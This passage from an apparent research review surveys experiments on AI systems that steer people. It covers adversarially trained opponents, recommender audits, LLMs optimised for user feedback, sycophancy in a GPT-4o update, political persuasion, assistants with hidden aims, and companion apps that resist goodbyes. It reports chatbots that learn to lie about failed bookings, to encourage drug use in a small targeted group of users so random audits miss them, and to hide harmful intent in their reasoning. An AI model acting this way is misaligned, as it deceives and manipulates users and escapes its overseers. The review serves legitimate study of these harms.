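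### Compared with what?

Even with perfect data on real people, an auditor would have to choose a baseline. Random recommendations also influence users, because they come from the platform's stock. If four-fifths of the videos on a platform are angry, a random feed is four-fifths angry, and the test counts a user who becomes angrier by watching it as having changed naturally. The baseline can also make good recommendations look suspicious. The listener whom a music service won over to jazz, for example, has moved a long way from where random songs would have led. Carroll and colleagues expect the test to flag some harmless recommenders, and treat a large difference as a reason to look more closely.

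Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, let the baseline vary with the purpose of the system. For some products it might be minimal intervention, and for teaching software it might be a human tutor. Under their proposal, which they call bounded influence, a system may change people's preferences, but only within limits:

gap at time t = distance between the preferences expected under the system and under the baseline

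sum of the gaps over the whole period ≤ B

each gap ≤ δ

Somebody has to choose B and δ, as well as the baseline. The formulas can also favour sudden changes over gradual ones. Suppose we measure a taste on a scale from 0 to 100, and one feed moves a user one point further from the baseline each week for ten weeks. The weekly gaps run from 1 to 10 and add up to 55. Another feed does nothing for nine weeks and then moves the user ten points in the tenth, so its gaps add up to only 10. B therefore favours the second feed. Kanwal and Tran want δ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap. The gap reaches 10 with both feeds, so δ treats them alike. Limiting how much the gap can grow from one week to the next would come closer to what they intend.

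An auditor would also have to calculate the gaps separately for different kinds of user. The agent that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained pushes left-wing users to the left and right-wing users to the right, so an average over all users would show hardly any movement.

Since preferences are hidden, Kanwal and Tran suggest that auditors could compare what people choose in a fixed situation. For example, a platform could randomly assign users to its normal feed or a baseline feed, and auditors could then compare what the two groups choose from the plain list mentioned earlier. The results would still need interpretation. Kanwal and Tran point out that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide when someone's preferences already reflect an addiction, because helping that person may require a large change.

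### People against a trained opponent

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested steering on real people. They first fitted a small neural network to records of people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions, to predict each player's next choice from the choices and results so far. They then used reinforcement learning to train an opponent against this network. The training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than any volunteer would play. They then recruited new people online to play against the trained opponent.

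In the main game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each round, the opponent set whether each square would pay. It was trained to get people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. Over 100 rounds it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't just make the target pay more often. The 157 participants still chose the target 70% of the time, rather than the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

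The opponent did this through timing. It usually began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once a player had settled on the target, the opponent rewarded it only occasionally, which was enough to keep the player there, and placed rewards on the other square, where the player was unlikely to find them. If the player wandered off, the opponent briefly rewarded the target more often. Some players tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go straight back. Against a simulated player with this habit, the opponent put a reward on the other square immediately after each failed visit.

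No one lied to the players about any result, and an inspector who counted the rewards would have found 25 on each side. The inspector could detect the manipulation only by comparing the rewards on offer with the rewards that players found. If the rewards had fallen at random, a player who chose the target 70 times would have found about 17 or 18 of the rewards there and 7 or 8 of those on the other square. A large departure from these numbers would suggest that something was placing rewards according to the player's habits. This check requires a record of the uncollected rewards as well as the collected ones. The equivalent for a feed would be a record of the items that the system could have shown but held back.

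The opponent also depended heavily on an accurate model of its target. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version on artificial players that learned by Q-learning. It got those players to choose the target 73% of the time, but managed only 58% against the network fitted to human play. The version trained on human play managed only 55% against the artificial players. Similarly, a recommender that has learned to steer invented users in the feed simulations described above may be poor at steering real ones, and the tactics it learns there may not be the ones to look for on a platform.

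The second game tested whether people could hold back a response. In 350 quick trials, players had to press a key when they saw a common signal, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The opponent controlled only the order of the signals, and the rare ones had to make up 10% of the total. It moved more of them towards the end, when people were more prone to mistakes, but kept them spread out so that players would not stay on their guard. The 139 players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The increase was modest, but the opponent achieved it by reordering the signals in the same way for everybody, without personal data or any information about how each player was doing.

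In the third game, the player was an investor and the opponent a trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor received 20 units and could hand over any part of them. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the trustee decided how much to return. For example, if the investor handed over 10 units, the trustee received 30. If the trustee then returned 10, both finished the round with 20. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one trustee to earn as much as possible for itself. It returned a lot at first to gain people's trust, cut its repayments sharply later and gave back nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

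They trained another trustee, by the same method, to make the two sides' earnings as equal as possible, and it significantly reduced the gap. This trustee also began by building trust, especially with people who had invested very little. Both trustees adapted to the investor's habits in ways the investor could not see. An investigator could not have told the fair trustee from the greedy one just by detecting that a system was modelling people and shaping their choices, and would also have needed to know who gained.

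### Altered explanations and images

The same approach works on decisions closer to everyday ones. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin studied people who made judgements with advice from an AI model, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. An explanation accompanied the advice and showed how much each fact about the person had contributed to it. Li and Yin trained a network to predict how people respond to such explanations and used it to rewrite them. The advice stayed the same, and the new explanation still had to support it. When they chose explanations that would push people towards high estimates for men and low ones for women, participants' decisions became less fair. Participants generally noticed nothing wrong with the explanations. Rewriting the explanations for a good purpose improved decisions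 in most of the tasks.

Li and Yin's network predicted only 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task, after training on data from 42 to 80 people. However, a designer who wants to influence people on average does not need to predict each person's decisions well.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) altered photographs very slightly so that image-recognition software would mistake their subjects for something else, such as a cat. They used no model of human behaviour to do this. They then showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, with no time limit, and asked which was more like a cat. People chose the version that the software rated more cat-like about three to seven percentage points more often than chance. The effect is real but small, and it appeared because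 the question gave people little other basis for choosing. Outside the laboratory, what a picture obviously shows would normally matter far more.

Other experiments put the opponent inside a group. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, 2026), an AI assistant has learned to work against its own small team, whose members decide how much influence to give it.

### Looking for drift in the logs

If a trained opponent changes how people respond to rewards, the change might be visible in their behaviour even when the opponent is hidden. George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) proposed an audit based on this idea in *Attractor Inversion*. The audit fits a neural network with only four internal units to a person's recorded choices. Small networks are easier to interpret than large ones, and other researchers had already used them to study how individuals decide. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024) used them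 for the kind of mathematical description the audit relies on, in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*. Neuroscience News' *Tiny AI Models Reveal How We Really Make Decisions* describes a related study in *Nature*.

When the fitted network receives the same event repeatedly, such as "chose the first square and got nothing", its internal state usually settles down. The preference between the two squares at that resting point is called a fixed point, and it summarises where the person's choices are heading if the event keeps happening. In the game with two squares, the fixed point for an unrewarded choice of the first square was −0.24 in ordinary play and 1.11 under the trained opponent. These log-odds correspond to a 44% and a 75% probability of preferring one square to the other. Only the fixed points for unrewarded choices moved significantly,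 as George and colleagues also report, while those for rewarded choices changed little.

This fits the tactics Dezfouli and colleagues described. A player who has learned that the target gives a reward only occasionally has less reason to leave it when no reward comes. In the two-signal game, the fixed point for the rare signal changed sign, from −2.81 to 1.32, and the one for the common signal split into several unstable points.

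The proposed audit fits a network to each user's log, calculates the fixed point for an unrewarded choice and raises an alarm if it lies outside the range found in people who have not been manipulated. George and colleagues also claim to predict who is vulnerable. People whose fixed points started lower were more susceptible (a correlation of −0.60), while the 36% who resisted had been almost indifferent between the squares at the start. Some of this relationship may follow from arithmetic alone. If susceptibility means how far the fixed point moved, and the opponent brought everyone to the same place, then those who started lowest would have moved furthest and the slope would be exactly −1, compared with the reported −0.86.

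The abstracts of *Attractor Inversion* do not name the source of the data. Both games, and the larger type of network that the small one replaces, match those used by Dezfouli and colleagues, who put their data online. George and colleagues therefore probably reanalysed data from the same players. If so, their results reinterpret the earlier experiment and don't add independent evidence that people can be steered. A fair test of the audit would use new logs, some with a hidden opponent and some without, and the auditors would not know which were which.

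False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a platform manipulates 1% of its million users, and an audit catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. The audit would flag 8,000 people correctly and 49,500 incorrectly, so about six in seven alarms would be false. Comparing whole groups would be more reliable. If an auditor could randomly assign users to two versions of a feed, a clear difference between the groups' average fixed points would be hard to explain by chance, even if no single user's result was reliable. The difference would show only that one version had changed people's behaviour, so the auditor would still have to find out whether they objected.

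### From two squares to a feed

The 70% result measures how far timing can move people who don't care which of two squares they click on. We should expect more resistance from somebody who dislikes football and keeps getting football videos. Dezfouli and colleagues also recorded choices only during the game, so they demonstrated control over behaviour, but not a lasting change in what people want.

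The audit is harder to apply to a feed, because the auditor needs to know which events count as rewards. In the game, a smiling face is a reward and a sad face is not, but a pause at a video in a feed could be either, and an auditor who guesses wrong will fit the network to the wrong history. Fixed points also describe what happens when the same event repeats, whereas a feed keeps offering new items. Even in the game with two signals, the rare signal made up only a tenth of the trials, so nobody saw the long run of rare signals that its fixed point describes.

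In some respects a feed would be the stronger opponent. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their opponent on the play of 484 people, gave it 100 rounds with each participant and made it share its rewards equally between the squares. A large platform has records of far more people, sees many of them every day for years and doesn't have to spread its rewards evenly. It can also choose from an enormous stock of items that people already find interesting, rather than only squares.

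An experiment somewhere between the two would be more informative than another game with squares. Volunteers could use a small feed of real videos for several weeks. Some would get a recommender trained on a model of their own choices, and others would get random videos. Before and after, everyone would choose from the same plain list and say what they would like to want. Kasirzadeh and Evans warn that experimenting on real users raises ethical questions, so the volunteers would have to know in advance that the feed might try to change their tastes. That knowledge could make them harder to steer than ordinary users.

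## Experiments with messages and chatbots optimised to persuade or please

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, let researchers study steering with words instead of coloured squares. Some researchers train a model on an audience's reactions and then examine what it writes. This can show that training a model for approval produces deceptive text, but not that the text would influence anyone. Others have people talk to a model and measure whether their beliefs or choices change. These experiments can show that the model influences people, but the researchers have usually told it what to aim for, so the results don't show that ordinary commercial training would produce the same behaviour.

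### Learning from a thumbs-up

Chatbot companies get user ratings for free, which makes it tempting to train on them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, then repeated the process with the new version.

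Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and gave it good ratings for encouraging them, so it learned to do that.

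Williams and colleagues had set up these users to reward bad advice, and they accept that many real people would not. They therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them from background details and give them that encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. An auditor who read 50 conversations chosen at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none of the targeted users.

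The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot. The reasoning the chatbot wrote before replying was also an unreliable warning, because it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

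Like the simulated feeds, this experiment shows that ordinary training can act on an incentive to manipulate, but not how real people would respond.

### Competing for sales, votes and likes

A model may also learn to mislead because of competition. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had pairs of messages compete for an audience of 20 simulated people. The messages were sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news stories. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, on the messages that most of the audience preferred. Their more successful method also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. They told the models to stay truthful throughout, and used a separate model to check the resulting messages for false or misleading claims.

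The table gives the results for the method that used comments. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of contests.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
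| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The percentages come from 1,024 texts per task, so some of the changes amount to only a few texts. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, while the checking model's three counts for the untrained version ranged from 18 to 26. The rise for Qwen on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to explain by chance. Llama's social media posts became more accurate.

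El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from one training method and the rise from the other, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was. When they described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, false claims in the election task did not rise on average, but misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still did. El and Zou count populism as a harm, though many voters would disagree.

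They also tested the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This effect on stated choices is real and closely matches the simulation. The share of misleading pitches rose by only a third of a percentage point, while the share of wins rose by about six points, so unless the checking model missed many misleading pitches, the trained model won mainly with pitches that were no less accurate. The few false pitches would still matter to buyers. One described a watch case as silicone when the product description mentioned no such material, and someone who bought it for that reason would have a fair complaint.

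### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes the public criticism.

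The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the user trial included thumbs-up ratings, so it partly measured what the model had been trained to achieve. If a model has learned to win approval by flattery, a test that measures approval will count the flattery as an improvement. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy at the time.

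This case shows the incentive better than any simulation, because OpenAI itself described the reward and the result. It is weaker evidence of an effect on users, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and published no comparison of outcomes for users of the two versions. The complaints show that some users rejected the behaviour once they noticed it, but we can't tell how many others were harmed or pleased.

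### Political persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports the largest experiment on people, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained.

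Giving the model personal information about the user added only about 0.4 percentage points to the effect, and a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6. Both are common fears, but they mattered less than expected. Some choices about training and instructions mattered more, and these usually made the models less accurate. All changes in the table are in percentage points.

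| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the reply with the best predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

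The experiment in the first row most closely resembles how a company might practise manipulative optimisation. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on past conversations to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift the user's opinion most, then sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An organisation with modest resources could therefore have a chatbot as persuasive as a leading company's product from the year before.

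With each of the persuasive changes, the models made more factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Models in those conditions made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the experiment. This amounts to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

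The false claims may be a by-product of saying so much. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, they found no sign that false claims persuaded people better than true ones.

### Persuasion by accurate information

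These results support the view that much of what researchers measure as AI persuasion is not manipulation. Across the experiment, 81% of the claims were accurate. Someone who changes their mind about a tax after hearing good evidence has learned something, whether a person or a machine supplied it. Great persuasive skill is not a sign of manipulation either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. Nobody would call the debaters manipulators just for being persuasive, and the same standard should apply to a chatbot that beats them.

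This view is right about accurate information that comes from an open advocate. A detector that flagged every effective message would also flag good teachers and health campaigns. But a chatbot that makes only true claims can still mislead by selecting them one-sidedly, as the example of the prosecutor's investigation showed in the section on formal models. The number of claims also matters. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and few people could check 22 claims in that time, so participants had to take most of them on trust.

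Hackenburg and colleagues showed a substantial effect on opinions but did not establish whether people would object to it. A follow-up could show participants the strongest opposing evidence, point out the false claims and ask whether they wanted to keep their new opinion. Measuring how much of the change lasts a month would not test this, since a mistaken belief can last as long as a sound one.

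### Assistants with hidden aims

People have more reason to object when an assistant that claims to help them is working for someone else. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 participants imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker within a budget or handling a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant based on GPT-4o and rated them again. One version was meant to help. Another secretly promoted one of the harmful options, and a third did the same but also had a list of psychological tactics it could use.

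In the shopping problems, participants switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the helpful assistant, 61.4% with the one that had a hidden aim and 59.6% with the one that also used the tactics. In the emotional problems, the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. The tactics did not increase the number of harmful choices, but they may have made the assistant's motive easier to detect. In the shopping problems, 28.9% of people who used the version with the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the hidden aim alone. Even so, more than three-quarters of participants in each manipulated group found the assistant helpful.

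This comes close to showing harm that users would reject, since the bad products did not meet the buyer's own requirements. But the buyer was imaginary and nobody spent money. The researchers also decided which ways of coping with a quarrel were harmful, and some participants might have disagreed.

Google DeepMind's researchers used higher stakes in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. Some participants read cards that favoured one side. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions either not to deceive or to use manipulative tactics. Afterwards, participants could, for example, sign a petition or put part of their bonus into the investment they had chosen. They did not learn until the end that the organisations and products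 were invented.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model had been told to use such tactics, and 8.8% when it had not. Yet the two versions were about equally effective, and both did better than the cards. In the investment task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing their views or getting them to risk their bonus. In the health task, it reversed people's views more often than the other version or the cards. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to estimate how much a chatbot will influence people, though the tactics may be objectionable in themselves. Results from India also differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a chatbot that passes a test in one country may not pass it elsewhere.

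People's beliefs changed less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other groups. These correlations do not show which tactics work. A model may appeal to guilt because it is already failing to persuade someone, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

Both studies show effects on beliefs or choices, but neither included an assistant that disclosed its aim while arguing for the same option, so we can't tell how much of the effect depended on secrecy. If disclosing the aim left the effect just as large, labelling such assistants would inform users but do little to protect them.

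### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Some chatbots influence people without giving them any information. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how apps that offer friendship or romance respond when a user says goodbye. They tested six apps 200 times each, using GPT-4o to play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did this.

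The five apps sell paid extras, and some also carry advertising, so their owners gain when people stay longer. Flourish, which is run as a public benefit corporation, sold no extras. This difference fits the idea that the incentive produced the behaviour, but one app is weak evidence. A chatbot playing a jealous lover may instead protest at a goodbye because jealous lovers do so in the stories it learned from. An investigator would need a company's training records to find out whether it had tuned its app to do this.

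De Freitas and colleagues then tested the effect on 1,161 US adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye message. If the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. If it said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 further messages. If it begged them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained the extra time and messages, depending on the reply, but enjoyment did not. Some people wrote back mainly to complain.

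The comparison is flawed because the polite farewell closed the conversation while the other replies invited an answer. A neutral question, such as whether the user wanted to save the chat, might have kept people chatting for a while too. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so participants may have been in less of a hurry than someone who really had to go.

Still, this is the most direct evidence in these experiments of an influence that people did not want. De Freitas and colleagues examined 250 conversations in which the participant wrote again after an emotional reply, and in 75.4% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Participants lost only a minute or so each time, but a companion app can delay its users like this every day.

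In a final experiment, people who saw such replies felt more manipulated and were more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the replies were needy or coercive. A company that wants to keep its users might therefore drop the needy and coercive ones out of self-interest. It would have less reason to drop appeals to curiosity, which kept people chatting longest and drew a negative reaction from only 4.1% of those who wrote back.

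## Field experiments that change what a feed shows

To find out how an ordinary feed affects people, researchers have to change the feeds that people already use, choosing at random whose feed changes. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a feed full of angry posts made its readers angry or attracted readers who were already angry. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody measured. If their opinions later differ by more than chance would explain, the change in the feed caused the difference.

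An experiment on a live platform also includes things a laboratory leaves out, such as real friends, real news and the habit of checking a phone. It still tests only one change, against one alternative, for a limited time. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu writes that only the platform can run such an experiment. Two teams working on X have since found ways to run experiments without the platform's help, but the largest experiments depended on it.

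### Switching ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

Before the 2020 US election, Meta partnered with academics to study the political effects of its platforms Facebook and Instagram. In an experiment that Andrew Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part for three months. A randomly chosen group got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and the rest kept the normal ranked feed.

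Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) summarises the results. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil or hateful content on Facebook. The feed did not significantly change their political knowledge, positions on issues or affective polarisation (the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one).

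Two companion experiments on Facebook, one removing reshared posts and the other showing fewer posts from like-minded sources, did not significantly change affective polarisation. Removing reshares reduced people's knowledge of the news. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quoted the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who wrote that changes to the feed "did not reduce polarization or improve political knowledge".

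These results rule out large effects of the changes tested, but small ones could have gone unnoticed. Cunningham (2023) put the margin of error for affective polarisation at about 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread) either way. In the US, affective polarisation grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. An experiment that changes one person's feed for a few weeks misses any effect that comes through friends and family or built up in earlier years. Cunningham roughly guesses that the total effect of social media would be 10 or 20 times what these experiments measure. An effect of 0.03 would then become 0.3 to 0.6, about a quarter to a half of the 40-year growth.

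Cunningham still doubts that social media explains most of the growth, which began about 20 years before social media existed and was fastest among the groups least likely to be online. The chronological feed also changed several things at once. If untrustworthy posts made people more hostile and the drop in uncivil posts made them less hostile, the two effects could have cancelled out.

*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment from the same project that made a narrower change. For three months, the researchers removed posts by repeat publishers of misinformation from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure to these sources fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes measured on each platform changed, including belief in false claims.

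On Facebook, the change removed only about three of the 250 posts a user viewed each day. Posts from untrustworthy sources made up 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but 23% of accounts received nearly 80% of them. The heaviest consumers of these posts showed no change either, although the estimates for them are less precise. A source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice, so the experiment could not test the effect of falsehoods they had missed.

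### The emergency changes of November 2020

Meta altered the ranked feed while the experiments were running. Around the election on 3 November 2020, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims about voter fraud. According to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's "break glass" measures*, they were meant to slow the spread of viral content and moderate inflammatory posts more heavily. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures, even though the measures affected the feed used as the comparison.

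Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which made ranking look protective. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) checked this with a different Meta dataset and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If the emergency measures caused all of that fall and had applied throughout the experiment, the normal ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content would have been only about 22% lower than the chronological feed's (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). But the fall covered only the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, so the correction is probably smaller.

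Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that they defined untrustworthy content differently, and that a surge in election falsehoods could have affected their estimate. Their criticism also applies more to what people saw than to what they came to believe. Cunningham says the average survey answer came about six weeks into the experiment, close to election day. Much of the exposure behind those answers therefore came before the drop.

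Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues reply that the system changed during the study, and that platforms, unlike researchers, do not register their plans in advance. A company could therefore improve its feed when it knows researchers are studying it. The 2020 measures had another obvious purpose, so they are not evidence that Meta did this.

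The argument then widened to the partnership, which allowed Meta to reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and did not allow it to censor findings. Wagner called this arrangement "independence by permission". In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the academics involved, agreed that companies have too much power over data but strongly rejected the charge that the project had let Meta control how variables were coded. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that relying on a platform's own classifiers and categories makes findings hard to replicate. It also criticises all the original papers for not mentioning the emergency measures. The academics could choose their questions and write what they liked, but they still depended on Meta to define misinformation and to keep the feed stable.

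### Switching ranking on at X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did not need X's permission, because X already let users choose between two feeds. One showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. The other ranked posts and added some from accounts the user did not follow. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Altogether, 4,965 people completed the study.

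Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced four groups, which let the researchers measure the effect of switching ranking on separately from the effect of switching it off.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
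|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative towards Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching on ranking raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved an index of all the questions on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), which would take someone in the middle of the range of opinion to about the 55th percentile. People became more likely to share Republican priorities, but their partisanship and affective polarisation did not change measurably.

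Switching ranking off did not undo any of this. The index moved by 0.02 in the conservative direction, if it moved at all. The reported P value implies a confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, so the experiment could have detected a reversal of 0.12.

On the three political questions in the table, people who switched to the ranked feed ended up close to those who had used it all along. This would make sense if ranking has most of its effect in the first weeks, but it could also be a coincidence, since the two groups had originally chosen different feeds.

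The researchers also examined what X was promoting. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the chronological feed had 2,781 likes on average, compared with 13,212 in the ranked feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while the share of liberal posts differed less, at 32.0% and 33.0%. News organisations' posts made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but only 11.3% of the ranked one, while political activists' posts made up 21.5% and 27.3%.

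Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift in opinion, although the conservative share of political posts rose only from 52.4% to 54.2% among them. Among Democrats it rose from 5.4% to 9.3%, but their views hardly changed, so the amount of extra conservative content does not explain whose opinions moved. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Republicans and independents were more receptive to conservative messages, but their sample was too small to test differences between subgroups reliably.

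### Why switching off reverses so little

Ranking also affected whom people followed. After switching it on, participants became more likely to follow conservative political activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. Because of these new follows, their chronological feeds would have shown 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

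A feed can therefore influence someone in two ways:

effect of switching on = effect of today's ranking + effect of accounts followed because of it

effect of switching off = −(effect of today's ranking)

Someone who switches ranking off still sees the accounts that it led them to follow. If those accounts do most of the persuading, switching it off will change little, however much the ranking influenced the person earlier. The Meta experiment compared two groups of people who had mostly used a ranked feed for years, so any lasting influence from those years would be present in both groups and wouldn't show up as a difference between them. The lack of change on Facebook and Instagram is what we would expect from a harmless ranker, but also from one that had already influenced people before the experiment began.

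Another possible explanation for the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users. In this study they were somewhat older and better educated, and used X more for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. A better test would randomly assign people to a feed when they open their first account, before they have followed anybody or chosen a setting.

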